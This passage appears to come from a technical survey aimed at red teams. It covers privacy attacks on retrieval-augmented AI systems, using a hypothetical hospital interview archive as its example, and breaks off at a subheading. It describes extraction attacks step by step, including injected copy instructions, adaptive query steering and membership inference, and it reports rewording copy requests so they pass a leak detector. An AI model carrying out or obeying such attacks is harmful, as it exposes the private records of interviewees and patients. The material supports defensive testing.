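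Annamalai and colleagues found that much more of the planted data survived in their copy of Clio. Before attempting any attack, they checked the system's short summaries of individual chats. With Claude 3 Haiku, the model in Clio's original design, 49 of 100 summaries included the invented patient's disease and 53 included the patient's gender.

The much lower figure from Clio's own tests, 1.5 percent, is compatible with this because the two teams counted different things. Tamkin and colleagues used ordinary conversations, most of which contained nothing private, and counted a summary only if it could identify a person or a specific group. Annamalai and colleagues put a disease in every chat and counted any mention of it. A disease alone rarely identifies anyone, but it is all an attacker needs if they can already tell whose chat it is.

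Newer models still leak planted facts. Guan and colleagues asked nine models ordinary clinical questions about the case reports with planted facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 revealed at least one planted fact in 89 percent of its answers without a privacy instruction and in 61 percent with one. The instruction cut the leak rate from 36 to 6 percent for details that help identify someone, but only from 88 to 61 percent for facts about mental health and cognition. It made almost no difference overall for another model, Qwen 3.6.

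These rates are high partly because Guan and colleagues designed the questions so that the planted facts would improve the answers. In one example, a patient lives in a car and has nowhere to refrigerate injections. A doctor planning the patient's discharge needs to know that, but a researcher reading about discharge problems in general does not. Their automatic judge also counted too many leaks. In a sample of answers, it flagged 64 percent, while human raters found leaks in 47 percent. It counted too few for GPT-5-nano, which wrote the longest answers, so a red team should check its judge against human readers separately for each model it tests.

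Shorter answers leaked less often. When Guan and colleagues limited GPT-5-nano to 100 words, the share of its answers with a leak fell from 55 to 15 percent, while their usefulness score fell only from 4.88 to 4.53 out of 5. An operator can set a word limit much more easily than retrain a model.

The most recent measurement concerns personal assistants rather than research summaries. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five models the stored details of invented users, each with one sensitive attribute such as diabetes or financial distress, and had them answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. When instructed to protect privacy, three of the models named the attribute in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Another model then read only the replies and made up to three guesses at the attribute. After subtracting its success on replies written without the sensitive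 details, the researchers found that it was right in 16 to 25 percent of cases. For instance, a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies suggests diabetes without naming it.

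## Verbatim extraction through queries

In those tests, users asked ordinary questions and private details appeared in the answers. An attacker can instead ask for the stored text itself. Verbatim extraction means recovering source text word for word, or nearly so. It can take very little effort in a retrieval pipeline, because the answering model has the source text in its input and only has to repeat it.

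In March 2024, Qi, Zhang and colleagues tried to extract stored text from 25 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people had set up with their own files in fields such as law, finance and medicine (*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, 2025). All 25 revealed some, 17 on the first query and eight on the second. An average query yielded about 750 words. These figures describe ChatGPT in early 2024, but newer copying attacks work on the same principle.

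### What counts as a copy

A red team may collect hundreds of answers, so it usually has software decide which ones contain copied text. A common measure is ROUGE-L recall, which compares an answer with one chunk:

ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest shared sequence / words in the chunk

The shared words must come in the same order in both texts, but other words may stand between them. In LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues count a chunk as leaked if its recall is above 0.5, a threshold they took from *Pirates of the RAG*, by Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues. With the hospital study's 200-word chunks, the threshold gives some odd results:

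| Text in the answer | Words shared with the chunk | Recall | Counts as a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the nurse's sentences | 45 | 0.23 | No |
| The consent statement read to every participant | 150 | 0.75 | Yes |
| A colleague's phone number | 1 | 0.005 | No |

The three sentences are the nurse's own words, but they make up less than a quarter of the chunk. Chance matches on words like "the" and "and" would raise the score somewhat, though probably not to 0.5. The phone number barely raises the score, although anyone could call it. The consent statement counts as a leak even though it reveals nothing about anyone. Printing it once can even count as five leaks if the model's input contains the opening chunks of five interviews, because all five then score above the threshold.

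Changing the threshold doesn't fix this. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.9 on OpenAI's o4-mini. For the attack from *Pirates of the RAG* on a collection of scientific abstracts, the result only fell from 52.1 to 52.0 percent. Their explanation is that a model usually copies whole chunks if it obeys the attacker and refuses outright if it doesn't. The threshold mattered more for emails, where the result for a weaker attack fell from 24.8 to 12.0 percent. All of these attacks tried to copy entire chunks, so the comparison provides little evidence about an answer that quotes three sentences.

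Other measures can also miss short copied passages. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) isolates the copied part of an answer and counts the edits needed to turn it into the stored document. The document counts as extracted if that number, adjusted for length, is small enough. The nurse's three sentences would not count under this test either, because most of the chunk is missing. LeakDojo also measures copying in unbroken runs, but it ignores runs shorter than 50 tokens.

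For interviews, a red team should record the longest run of copied words and count personal details separately from chunks, after removing text that appears in many records. The two counts can rank attacks differently. In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on a store of medical conversations with Llama 2 as the answering model. An attack called RAG-Thief recovered 316 different chunks but only 15 personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. The older attack by Qi, Zhang and colleagues recovered only 208 chunks but 34 personal details, which is worse for the patients.

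### Steering the search

A copying query has two parts. The first is text on some topic, which the retriever uses to choose which chunks to put in the model's input. The second is an instruction to repeat that input, which is a direct prompt injection. If the topics vary too little between queries, the attacker keeps getting the same few chunks, and if the model ignores the instruction, the attacker gets an ordinary answer.

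The two parts can interfere with each other because the retriever usually turns the whole message into one vector. A long instruction can pull every query toward the same region of the store, whatever its topic. He and colleagues give this as one reason long, elaborate instructions that work against chatbots may work badly against retrieval pipelines.

The simplest way to vary the topics is to prepare a list in advance. TGTB, one of the attacks in LeakDojo, uses snippets of web pages. Qi, Zhang and colleagues used questions from an old public dataset when they attacked pipelines they had built themselves. Both strategies are fixed, meaning that the answers don't affect later queries.

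Adaptive strategies base new queries on what the attacker has already collected. In the attack by Di Maio and colleagues, software starts from a common word. Whenever an answer contains a new chunk, a language model on the attacker's computer picks out the chunk's topics and adds them to a list with a high score. A topic loses points when it leads to chunks the attacker already has. The software favors high-scoring topics when it writes the next query, but sometimes tries others, and it stops when every score reaches zero. In the hospital archive, a chunk about night shifts might lead to queries about staffing, then fatigue, then wrong doses. Once "night shifts" brings back mostly familiar passages, the software turns to other topics. RAG-Thief instead takes a stolen passage, guesses what might come before or after it, and uses the guess as the next query.

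Adaptive queries are not always better. LeakDojo's results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash show how many different chunks each strategy retrieved, as a share of the most it could have retrieved:

| Collection | Records | TGTB (fixed) | *Pirates of the RAG* (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 3,633 | 37.2% | 50.5% |
| Scientific | 5,183 | 37.7% | 52.9% |
| Financial | 57,638 | 67.7% | 65.4% |
| Enron emails | 577,401 | 87.4% | 88.4% |

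The adaptive strategy helped a great deal in the two small collections and hardly at all in the two large ones, probably because 200 unrelated queries seldom retrieve the same passage twice from a large collection. Repeats would become more common over thousands of queries, so adapting should help more in a longer attack.

One adaptive attack, DGEA, searches for a query whose vector is as far as possible from the chunks already collected. It did far worse than the fixed attack, reaching only 15.2 percent on the Enron emails. Yet in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026), DGEA explored the store better than the other five attacks. The results probably differ because of what the attacker knows about the target's embedding model. DGEA calculates vectors with its own embedding model, and its performance in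 the benchmark dropped sharply when the target used a different one, while attacks written in natural language lost little. An operator who publishes the name of the embedding model therefore helps attackers who use DGEA much more than those who use natural-language attacks.

Even good adaptive attacks waste queries. Most are designed to avoid chunks they have already collected but don't check whether a new query resembles earlier ones. When Qi, Sahu and colleagues added that check to six attacks, all six retrieved a larger share of new material. The share rose from 60.9 to 67.2 percent for DGEA and from 56.9 to 71.8 percent for an attack that targets randomly chosen vectors. A red team that uses published attacks unchanged may therefore be testing with attacks that are easy to improve.

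### Coverage, trigger rate and leakage

LeakDojo measures the two parts of an attack separately, and then the result. If an attacker sends N queries and the system retrieves k chunks for each:

- retrieval coverage = different chunks retrieved / (k × N)
- leak-trigger rate = queries whose answer copies at least one chunk / N
- cumulative leakage = different chunks copied / (k × N)

Suppose a red team sends the hospital system 10 queries and the system retrieves 5 chunks each time. It could retrieve at most 50 different chunks, but because of repeats it retrieves only 30, so coverage is 30/50, or 60 percent. Eight of the 10 answers copy at least one chunk, so the trigger rate is 80 percent. Together, those answers copy 21 different chunks, so cumulative leakage is 21/50, or 42 percent.

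The 42 percent is a share of what the ten queries could have obtained, not of the whole archive. With 2,000 interviews of about thirty chunks each, the archive holds some 60,000 chunks, so the 21 that the red team obtained are 0.035 percent of it. A perfect attack with the same queries would have obtained 0.083 percent. In a pilot study with only 100 chunks, the same 21 would be about a fifth of the archive.

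Ranking results by the share of retrievable records leaked can give the opposite order from ranking them by the share of the whole collection leaked. The highest leakage in LeakDojo was 88.3 percent, for *Pirates of the RAG* on the Enron emails with Gemini 3 Flash. With 200 queries retrieving five records each, that is about 883 emails, or 0.15 percent of the archive. On the medical collection, the same attack and model leaked 50.1 percent, or about 501 records, but these made up nearly 14 percent of the collection.

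Percentages of a whole database need the same care. Qi, Zhang and colleagues also sent 100 queries to each of two custom GPTs. They recovered 41 percent of a 77,000-word Harry Potter book from one and 3 percent of a 1,569,000-word collection of Wikipedia articles from the other. The 3 percent was more text, at about 50,000 words compared with 32,000. It was also better evidence of extraction, because the articles were too recent to have been in the model's training data, whereas the model may well have memorized the book.

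The results also depend on when the attacker stops. Zhang and colleagues let *Pirates of the RAG* continue well past 200 queries against one of their smaller collections. The attack covered 30 percent of the collection after 500 queries, 47 percent after 1,000 and 84 percent after 6,000. The last thousand queries added only 1.5 percentage points, but by then little was left to find. A 200-query test is useful for comparing attacks and realistic for an attacker trying to avoid notice, but it does not show what a patient attacker could collect over several months or with several accounts.

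### Why the same attack succeeds and fails

LeakDojo (Zhang et al., May 2026) tested six attacks on fourteen models and four collections of records. The main results are averages over three versions of the pipeline: a basic one, one with a reranker, and one with both a reranker and a rewriter.

They found that multiplying coverage by the trigger rate gives a good estimate of cumulative leakage. The rule makes sense if the model, when it obeys, copies everything in front of it. Some rows fit better than others:

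| Attack, answering model and records | Coverage | Trigger rate | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pirates of the RAG*, Gemini 3 Flash, emails | 88.4% | 100% | 88.4% | 88.3% |
| *Pirates of the RAG*, DeepSeek-V3, emails | 75.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| RAG-Thief, DeepSeek-V3, emails | 74.8% | 97.3% | 72.8% | 64.4% |
| RAG-Thief, GPT-5.1, emails | 57.6% | 4.0% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
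| IKEA, DeepSeek-V3, financial | 61.1% | 71.8% | 43.9% | 22.9% |

The last row is far off because an answer counts toward the trigger rate even if it copies only one of its five chunks. About 144 of IKEA's 200 queries triggered a leak but produced only about 229 different chunks, an average of fewer than two each. The rule is slightly too low in the fourth row. Only about eight queries worked there, and so few queries rarely retrieve the same chunks, so they yielded 33 of a possible 40. The rule helps show which part of an attack is failing, but a red team should still count the chunks.

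In LeakDojo, leakage from *Pirates of the RAG* fell from 88.3 to 6.8 percent when Zhang and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with DeepSeek-V3. As the table shows, retrieval got only a little worse. Nearly all of the drop came from the trigger rate, because DeepSeek-V3 seldom obeyed the instruction to copy.

But DeepSeek-V3 followed RAG-Thief's instruction, a differently worded request for much the same thing, on 97 percent of queries. With GPT-5.1 the ranking was reversed, and *Pirates of the RAG* triggered a leak on 99 percent of queries and RAG-Thief on 4 percent. A red team should therefore combine each way of steering the search with several ways of asking for the text, rather than testing published attacks only as written.

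Zhang and colleagues swapped instructions between attacks on the scientific collection, with Qwen3-8B answering. TGTB leaked 18.8 percent with its own instruction and 37.9 percent with RAG-Thief's. The best original attack reached 56.3 percent, and the best combination reached 63.2 percent. They conclude that the instruction and the rest of the query contribute independently. For most of the attacks, coverage stayed nearly the same whichever instruction they used, but for one it ranged from 18.5 to 48.1 percent. The instruction may have affected what the retriever returned, or the topics may have differed between runs.

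Models that are better at following instructions also tend to leak more. Zhang and colleagues compared trigger rates with scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, and found a correlation of r = 0.578 (p = 0.039). Differences in IFEval scores therefore account for roughly a third of the variation in trigger rates (r² ≈ 0.33). With so few models, the correlation doesn't show whether instruction-following or some other difference between them explains the leakage.

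Older experiments make a causal link more plausible. Qi, Zhang and colleagues compared four models before and after training to follow instructions. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the retrieved text, the trained versions scored 66 points higher on average. Within the Llama 2 family, the score rose from 80 for the smallest model to 90 for the largest. An operator who upgrades to a more capable model should therefore repeat the test. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1, the most recent models in LeakDojo.

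### A stronger attack

ALDEN, which Lyu and colleagues also presented in May 2026, steers queries more effectively. It groups the topics found in stolen chunks to estimate what the whole store covers, and gradually shifts its queries from common topics to neglected ones. It also picks topics that are far apart, so each query is more likely to retrieve new material.

Lyu and colleagues compared ALDEN with five earlier attacks, giving each 250 queries with three chunks retrieved per query. On the medical conversations, with GPT-4 answering, ALDEN recovered 688 different chunks, and the best earlier attack, *Pirates of the RAG*, recovered 475. When they aimed the attacks at personal details, ALDEN found 530 and the best earlier attack found 101. The complete run took less than two hours, and writing the queries with a small commercial model cost about two cents.

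ALDEN recovered more when it combined the estimate of topics with the spread than when it used either alone. With Llama 2 answering, it recovered 574 chunks in the test aimed at personal details, compared with 461 using only the estimate, 450 using only the spread, and 445 for *Pirates of the RAG*. Lyu and colleagues also gave the attack the true distribution of topics, which it would normally have to estimate. This improved the results only slightly, so an attacker who starts out knowing nothing about a store may soon do almost as well as one who knows its topics.

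Each attack made 250 queries that retrieved three chunks each, so it could retrieve at most 750 chunks, counting repeats. Lyu and colleagues report totals as high as 1,714, so they must have counted something smaller than a retrieved chunk at least some of the time. The counts of distinct chunks stay below 750 but may be inflated in the same way. The answering models were also old for 2026. The comparison is therefore better evidence that ALDEN steers well than of how much a current system would leak.

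### Defenses against copying

An operator can try to stop a copying attack before retrieval, during retrieval or when the model writes its answer. Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared defenses at all three stages in a benchmark they presented at the KDD conference in August 2026. They ran six attacks against four defenses, using medical conversations, Enron emails, Harry Potter text and descriptions of Pokémon.

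The earliest defense uses a language model to screen each query and reject any that seem to ask for stored text. It blocked most queries from five of the attacks but did not stop IKEA, which in its original form uses ordinary-looking questions to get paraphrases instead of copies.

Copying attacks can also get past such a check if their wording hides the request to copy. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar detector on the financial collection with DeepSeek-V3. The detector cut leakage from their strongest attack from 57.5 to 0.2 percent. They then rewrote the instruction so that copying looked like a routine step in handling data, and leakage rose to 59.6 percent with the detector still running. The 0.2 percent figure therefore reflected how obvious the original wording was. A red team that tests a detector only with published attacks is likely to get a similarly misleading low figure.

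Filtering the answers reduced the 59.6 percent to 26.5 percent. The filter blocked any answer whose ROUGE-L F1 score against the retrieved text was above 0.5. Unlike recall, F1 goes down when the answer contains extra text. If a filter compares the answer with one chunk at a time, an answer that copies five chunks of equal length scores only 0.33 against each, and passes. Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether the leaks got through this way, but an operator can avoid the problem by filtering on recall or comparing the answer with all the retrieved text at once.

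Another defense is to tell the answering model not to reveal the retrieved text. This reduced copying in most cases in the KDD benchmark, but when Qi, Zhang and colleagues tried it on Llama 3 8B, the share of text they could reconstruct fell only from 88.9 to 87.6 percent. Changing how the model weighs the positions of texts in its input lowered the share to 58.0 percent, and combining the two defenses lowered it to 52.3 percent.

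#### Asking for a summary

The defense closest to a research-summary system's normal work is to instruct the model to summarize the retrieved text and include only what the question requires. This also helps against attackers who send random topics, because the model has nothing to summarize if none of the retrieved text is relevant.

In the KDD benchmark, the defensive instruction reduced overlap with the source text for all six attacks, but by very different amounts. When Qi, Sahu and colleagues tested the instruction against an attack made of random word fragments, overlap fell from 100 to 4 percent on Vietnamese medical records and from 61 to 36 percent on Chinese medical records.

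LeakDojo's summarizer runs as a separate step before the answering model. Zhang and colleagues tested it with six models on three collections. Average leakage fell from 6.4 to 0.6 percent on the scientific records, from 17.6 to 6.8 percent on the financial ones, and from 11.4 to 7.7 percent on the medical ones. Leakage rose in two of the eighteen combinations of model and collection, both involving medical records.

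These figures probably overstate the protection, because the summarizer was told to copy exactly the parts of each sentence that bear on the question, including all numbers and dates. If it keeps 80 words of a 200-word chunk, recall cannot exceed 0.4 unless other words happen to match, and LeakDojo records no leak. The nurse's sentence about the tenfold dose could pass through this summarizer unchanged. For a fair test, the red team should look for short copied passages in the answers as well as whole chunks.

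Lyu and colleagues also had a model summarize the retrieved documents before passing them to the answering model, but this did little to reduce the amount of data ALDEN extracted. "Summarization" thus covers several defenses with different results, and an operator has to test the one it uses.

#### Stricter retrieval

A retrieval threshold makes the system ignore any chunk whose similarity to the query is below a minimum, even if it is among the k best. This works well against queries that are unlike the stored text. In the KDD benchmark, DGEA's queries typically had a similarity of around 0.2, and a threshold reduced its retrieval score from 60.9 to 24.0 percent. RAG-Thief, which appears there under its later name CopyBreak, writes queries that resemble the stored text and have a similarity of around 0.4. Its retrieval score fell only from 26.5 to 22.4 percent.

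IKEA's score rose from 24.5 to 31.3 percent, but the attacker may not have got more. The benchmark divides the number of different chunks by the number actually retrieved, whereas LeakDojo divides by the most the attack could have retrieved. A threshold that removes mostly repeats can therefore raise the benchmark's percentage even though the attacker gets fewer chunks.

With thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7, nearly all the attacks retrieved almost nothing, but the system also found far fewer of the passages it needed to answer legitimate users' questions. In the hospital study, a strict threshold would tend to exclude passages that describe an event in unexpected words. The nurse's account might be among the first excluded, and researchers would get a distorted picture of why errors go unreported.

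A similarity threshold that works in one system may not work in another. LeakDojo's retriever had a minimum similarity of 0.75, higher than any in the KDD tests, and the leak rate for the Enron emails was still 88.3 percent. Embedding models distribute their scores differently, so 0.75 can be strict for one and lenient for another. An operator has to set the threshold using real questions and the system's own embedding model, and measure how many useful passages it excludes.

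#### Changing what the system stores

How an operator splits records into chunks also affects copying. Qi, Zhang and colleagues found that models copied more when chunks ended at the end of a sentence, probably because coherent text is easier to reproduce. Ending chunks there also improves answers. Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared whole records, overlapping fixed-length chunks, and short statements of the form "person, relation, thing". For the same amount of retrieved text, the overlapping chunks gave attackers the least private information, partly because the overlaps repeated text the attackers already had. The short statements gave them the most because they contained little else.

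A more thorough solution is to have a language model rewrite every record before it enters the store, and to keep the originals out of the pipeline. This defense, called SAGE, reduced similarity to the original text more than any other that Qi, Sahu and colleagues compared at the answering stage. They tested it only on the two smaller collections because of the cost. Rewriting 26,000 Harry Potter records cost about $34 and took about 30 hours. They estimated that rewriting 112,000 medical conversations would cost $217 and rewriting 517,000 Enron emails would cost $6,097, and that each would take more than ten days.

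Rewriting the hospital archive's 60,000 chunks would probably cost somewhere between what it cost for the Harry Potter records and for the medical conversations, which is much less than the cost of interviewing 2,000 people. The researchers may need the participants' exact words for their own analysis, so they would have to keep the transcripts somewhere else. An attacker could then no longer copy the nurse's sentences from the pipeline, but a faithful rewrite would still include the tenfold dose and the report she never filed.

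## Disclosure without copied text

Measures of copying will show almost no leakage from a rewritten archive, even if an answer retells the nurse's overdose story in new words. A red team therefore also needs a rule for paraphrases, but the rule can't count every paraphrase as a leak, because the system's job is to paraphrase the records.

### When a paraphrase is an extraction

One workable rule is that a statement is a summary if the system would still make it after any single interview was deleted. Otherwise, it is one person's information in different words. The red team can test this by deleting interviews, as it would for text learned in training, and repeating the question several times because answers vary from run to run.

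The general finding that several nurses left errors unreported passes easily, because many other interviews support it.

The overdose story fails because only one interview contains it. The new wording keeps the dose, the drug and the missing report, so a colleague would recognize the nurse as easily as from a quotation. Whether the system has done anything wrong depends on what the researchers promised the participants. Interview studies often publish single anecdotes without names, and if the participants agreed to that, the only remaining question is whether the details identify someone. If the researchers promised to release only group findings, the story is an extraction even if nobody could identify her. The operator should therefore decide before the test how many records must support a statement, much as an aggregate-summary system sets a minimum cluster size.

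A retelling of the whole transcript counts as an extraction under almost any promise, even if it copies no sentences. A tester could ask forty questions, each about one small detail, and assemble the answers into a 3,000-word account that follows the nurse's interview from beginning to end. A red team that judges answers one at a time could pass all forty, so it should also apply the rule to everything the tester has collected.

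The deletion check can miss a leak when two records describe the same event. If the colleague who caught the error also gave an interview, deleting only the nurse's transcript leaves the story in the store, so the red team has to delete both records.

Deleting records and repeating questions is slow, so most studies score paraphrases by semantic similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between the answer's vector a and the source text's vector c:

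similarity(a, c) = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ) / (|a| × |c|)

Here |a| and |c| are the lengths of the vectors. Texts with nearly the same meaning score close to 1, but so can texts that merely share a topic. *Five Queries Are Enough* (Nguyen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system answering a question about a study of industrial chemicals in girls' blood. One sentence of the answer said only that the excerpts lacked the necessary detail. It scored 0.72, above the researchers' cut-off of 0.7, although it revealed nothing from the study. The score can also be low when an answer does disclose a fact from the source. In another of the paper's examples, a record gives a dose as 500 mg twice daily and an answer gives it as 1 g per day, which is the same fact, but the similarity is below 0.4.

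They prefer to test for entailment, meaning whether a statement follows from a text. A language model trained for this task gave the uninformative sentence a probability of only 0.24. Entailment also fits the rule about single records, because a statement that follows only from the nurse's interview is a strong candidate for a leak.

### IKEA

The best-known attack that relies on paraphrase is the Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack (IKEA). *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a way to collect a store's contents through questions an ordinary user might ask. The attacker needs to know only the store's general topic, and can usually infer this by comparing the system's answers with those of a model that has no store.

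The attacker's software starts with a list of keywords that are related to the topic but differ from one another. For the hospital archive, they might include staffing, shift handovers and drug errors. A language model writes a natural question around one keyword, and the software saves the answer. If the answer is a refusal or irrelevant, the software becomes less likely to pick similar keywords.

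After a useful answer, the software explores nearby material. It considers only new keywords that satisfy

similarity(keyword, answer) ≥ 0.5 × similarity(question, answer)

and picks the one least similar to the question it has just asked. This keeps the search close to what the store contains while moving it away from what the attacker has already covered. If a question about drug errors brings back an answer that mentions night shifts, the next question might be about fatigue. When questions or answers start to repeat, the software returns to its original list.

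Wang and colleagues sent 256 questions to each store. A combination of three defenses that screen or constrain queries completely stopped RAG-Thief, DGEA and *Pirates of the RAG*, but had almost no effect on IKEA. Two detectors that look for suspicious patterns in a user's questions caught 24 and 11 percent of IKEA's queries when set to flag no more than 10 percent of ordinary queries by mistake. Mixing unrelated documents into the retrieved text weakened the attack, but it also reduced the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a collection of Pokémon descriptions from 94 percent to zero.

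These results show that IKEA is hard to block. How much it extracts depends on the measure. Without defenses, IKEA scored as follows on a store of medical conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B answering:

| Measure | What it counts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction efficiency | Different documents retrieved for questions the system didn't refuse, as a share of the most it could retrieve | 0.87 |
| Attack success rate | Questions the system didn't refuse | 0.92 |
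| Chunk recovery rate | Word overlap between an answer and the closest retrieved document | 0.28 |
| Semantic similarity | Similarity between an answer and the retrieved documents | 0.71 |

The two high scores are weak evidence of disclosure. A harmless answer about the value of sleep would count as a success, and every document retrieved for it would count as extracted, even if the user saw none of the documents' contents. Wang and colleagues describe an efficiency score of 0.91 from another version of this test as extracting over 91 percent of text chunks. But the system kept four documents per question, so 256 questions could retrieve at most 1,024. The score therefore represents about 930 of the 112,000 documents in the store, or less than 1 percent.

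The similarity score needs a baseline. Wang and colleagues supplied one by putting the same questions to the same model without the store:

| Collection | Similarity without the store | Similarity with the store |
|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Harry Potter | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Pokémon | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Most of each score comes from the answers staying on topic. The difference is still real, and word overlap with the documents roughly doubled when the model had the store, so the answers did include some of its contents. Wang and colleagues also attacked a store of BBC articles from June 2025 and measured a similarity of 0.70. The model could not have memorized these articles because they were not available during its training, but without a baseline for the same questions, we can't tell how much of the similarity came from the store.

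#### A substitute built from the answers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use the answers to build a rival system. They put 512 questions to the Pokémon system with its defenses on, loaded the answers into a new retrieval pipeline, and gave that pipeline multiple-choice questions. It got 41 to 43 percent right, depending on the defense. Rival systems built with RAG-Thief and DGEA got at most 3 percent right.

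The researchers describe the substitute's performance as close to the original's. In another test, however, the original Pokémon system got 92 to 94 percent right. The two set-ups may have differed, but if they were comparable, the substitute was less than half as accurate. The substitute came much closer on a task that matches symptoms to diagnoses, scoring 38 percent against the original's 41 percent. That comparison doesn't include a model without a store, so some of the substitute's correct answers may come from general medical knowledge.

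A substitute mainly threatens whoever paid for the data. A rival could build a useful medical assistant from these answers without learning anything about a particular patient, while an attacker could learn the nurse's whole story and still have a useless substitute. A red team working on interviews should therefore not use the substitute's accuracy to measure privacy.

### Why IKEA scores lower in LeakDojo

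In LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues got much lower scores for IKEA:

| Test | What counts | IKEA's average |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, five collections, no defenses | Documents retrieved for questions not refused | 68% |
| Zhang and colleagues, coverage | Chunks retrieved | 39.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, cumulative leakage | Chunks copied into an answer, with recall above 0.5 | 11.5% |

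The stricter success criterion can explain at most about half of the roughly 56-point gap between 68 and 11.5 percent. Coverage is LeakDojo's closest equivalent to Wang and colleagues' efficiency score, since neither requires the text to appear in an answer, so the criterion can account for no more than the drop from 39.0 to 11.5 percent. The true share may be smaller because coverage includes questions that the model refused, which would fail under either criterion.

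The other half arises at retrieval, and no experiment isolates its cause. The two teams used different collections, retrievers and question-writing models. The collection seems to matter a lot, because IKEA's coverage in LeakDojo was 14 to 16 percent on scientific abstracts but 61 to 68 percent on financial texts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because IKEA averaged only 24.5 percent in the KDD benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, which shared three of its four collections with Wang and colleagues' study and used a similar retrieval measure.

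LeakDojo also changed the attack. IKEA is designed to avoid asking for copies, but LeakDojo counts only copied text as a leak, so Zhang and colleagues added a copying instruction. When they tried six different instructions on the scientific abstracts, coverage stayed between 14.7 and 15.4 percent, so the wording made little difference to retrieval. They did not run IKEA without a copying instruction. LeakDojo would probably record even less leakage from the original attack, because the answers it produces share too few words with the documents.

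Qi, Sahu and colleagues ran IKEA in its original form and scored wording and meaning separately. IKEA's answers revealed much less of the retrieved text than the copying attacks did. This fits with IKEA being stealthy but inefficient, and it makes both the 68 and 11.5 percent figures poor estimates of what a reader learns. A red team could get a better estimate by planting facts in the records, running IKEA as designed, and counting how many of those facts appear in the answers, however they are worded.

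### Which sentences came from the store

An attacker doesn't know which facts are in the records. If the attacker asks why nurses leave errors unreported, the hospital system might reply that many fear blame, that reporting forms take too long, and that one nurse didn't report a tenfold overdose. A language model could have written the first two points without any interviews, and it could have invented the third. Security researchers use the term "attribution" for the task of tracing each statement to its source.

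Some success measures don't check whether an answer draws on the retrieved records. In the KDD benchmark, a query succeeds if a judge model rates the answer informative and the retriever has returned at least one target record. An answer written entirely from the answering model's general knowledge can therefore count as a success.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*, built an attack that identifies which sentences in a system's answer contain private data from its document store. They first repeated two earlier attacks and found that private material made up only a small part of the output. Their own method sends each query both to the retrieval pipeline and to an ordinary language model without access to the store. Software splits the two answers into sentences and measures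 how similar each sentence from the pipeline is to those from the ordinary model. It then adjusts the scores with an entailment model, because a sentence calling a drug safe can look very similar to one calling it unsafe. A small neural network uses the adjusted scores to classify each sentence.

If the attacker doesn't know what the store is about, the software starts with broad questions and adds any private details it finds to its next questions. Chen and colleagues report over 90 percent accuracy when a store covers one field and 80 percent when it covers several.

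Chen and colleagues' method would be less precise against a research-summary system. The hospital study's general findings also come from the store, and an ordinary model wouldn't produce them without it. The classifier could therefore flag a legitimate finding, such as a difference between day and night shifts, along with the overdose story, because it traces sentences to the store and not to one person's record. Chen and colleagues also exclude anything the ordinary model can produce without the store, on the grounds that it is public. That is reasonable for textbook facts, but the model may also produce a private detail that happens to be correct, and the system's answer would then confirm it.

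A red team with its own test copy can find leaks without the classifier by comparing each sentence with the records. The classifier is useful for estimating what an outsider could do, because an attacker who can't tell true details from invented ones gains less from the same answers.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record is in the store. The attacker usually already has the record, or something close to it. Suppose an employer has a copy of an employee's referral letter, which mentions only tiredness and weight loss. If the employer discovers that the letter is in the store of a clinic that treats only HIV patients, the employer learns the diagnosis, even if the system discloses none of the letter's text. In the hospital study, an attacker would learn only that someone gave an interview about workload, which is less serious, though the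 researchers may have promised to keep that confidential too.

In 2024, Maya Anderson, Guy Amit and Abigail Goldsteen published an early version of the attack for retrieval pipelines. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the attacker asks the system whether a given passage appears in its retrieved text. This takes one query, but a filter can easily recognize the question's fixed form. In 2025, Ali Naseh and colleagues replaced the fixed question with natural ones that the system should be able to answer only if it has the document. The attacker compares the replies with answers from another model. These questions look ordinary, but the method needs about 30 of them per document.

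Nguyen and colleagues reduced this to five by asking broader questions. A language model writes questions about the beginning, middle and end of the document, and the attacker puts a short summary of the document in front of each one to help the retriever find it. An entailment model then checks the replies against the document. For n questions, the score is

score = (supported replies − "don't know" replies) / n

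A reply counts as supported if at least one of its sentences follows from the document. If a tester asks five questions about the nurse's interview and gets four supported replies and one "don't know", the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. A score above some threshold means the document is probably in the store.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their attack on three collections of scientific and medical texts, each with 1,000 documents in the store and 1,000 outside it. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a random document from inside the store scores higher than a random one from outside. Guessing gives 0.5. The new attack scored between 0.757 and 0.991, depending on the collection and the answering model. Naseh and colleagues' attack scored between 0.627 and 0.930, but Nguyen and colleagues gave it only five questions, far fewer than it was designed for. The answering models were also small,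 with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

A high AUC can hide many false alarms, so the researchers also set the threshold to wrongly flag only 1 percent of documents outside the store. The attack then found between 31 and 91 percent of the documents in the store. Even the best result may be unconvincing in practice, because half the documents in the test were in the store. If an attacker checked 10,000 documents and only 100 were in the store, the attack at its best rate would correctly identify about 91 and wrongly flag 99. If 2,000 were in the store, it would correctly identify about 1,812 and wrongly flag 80. A red team should estimate what share of the documents checked by a real attacker would be in the store.

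#### A fair comparison set

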